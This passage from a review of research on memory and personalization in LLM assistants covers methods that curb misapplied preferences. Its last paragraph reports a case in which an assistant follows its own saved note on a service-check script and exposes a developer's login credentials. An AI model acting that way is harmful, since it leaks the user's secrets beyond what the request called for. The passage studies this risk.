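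Separating the decision from the answer has better support. Jang and colleagues had models decide in one call which preferences applied, then gave them those decisions when they wrote the answer. On *BenchPreS*, this cut Gemma 4 31B's score for unsuitable preferences from 9.4 to 1.1, while suitable ones still showed in answers as strongly as before. On the other dataset, the score fell less, from 8.3 to 5.2 for preferences stated outright. Subtracting the measured shift from the decision score also helped in most cases. Both methods rely on the model judging well when it only has to decide, and neither restores a reason or limit missing from a note.

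*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) proposes sorting memories under headings such as health, education and finance before the model reads them. This could stop the model from applying a rule about coding chores to a payment. It is less likely to help with the coffee drinker, whose preference and request belong under the same heading in both situations.

Procedures that an agent writes for itself need limits too. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes an assistant that has handled a developer's configurations for weeks. The assistant writes a script to check whether a service is running and saves a note on how to use it. When the user later asks for the check, the assistant follows the note and exposes login credentials. A system that stored only the scope of users' requests would have missed this problem, because nobody had expressed a preference.
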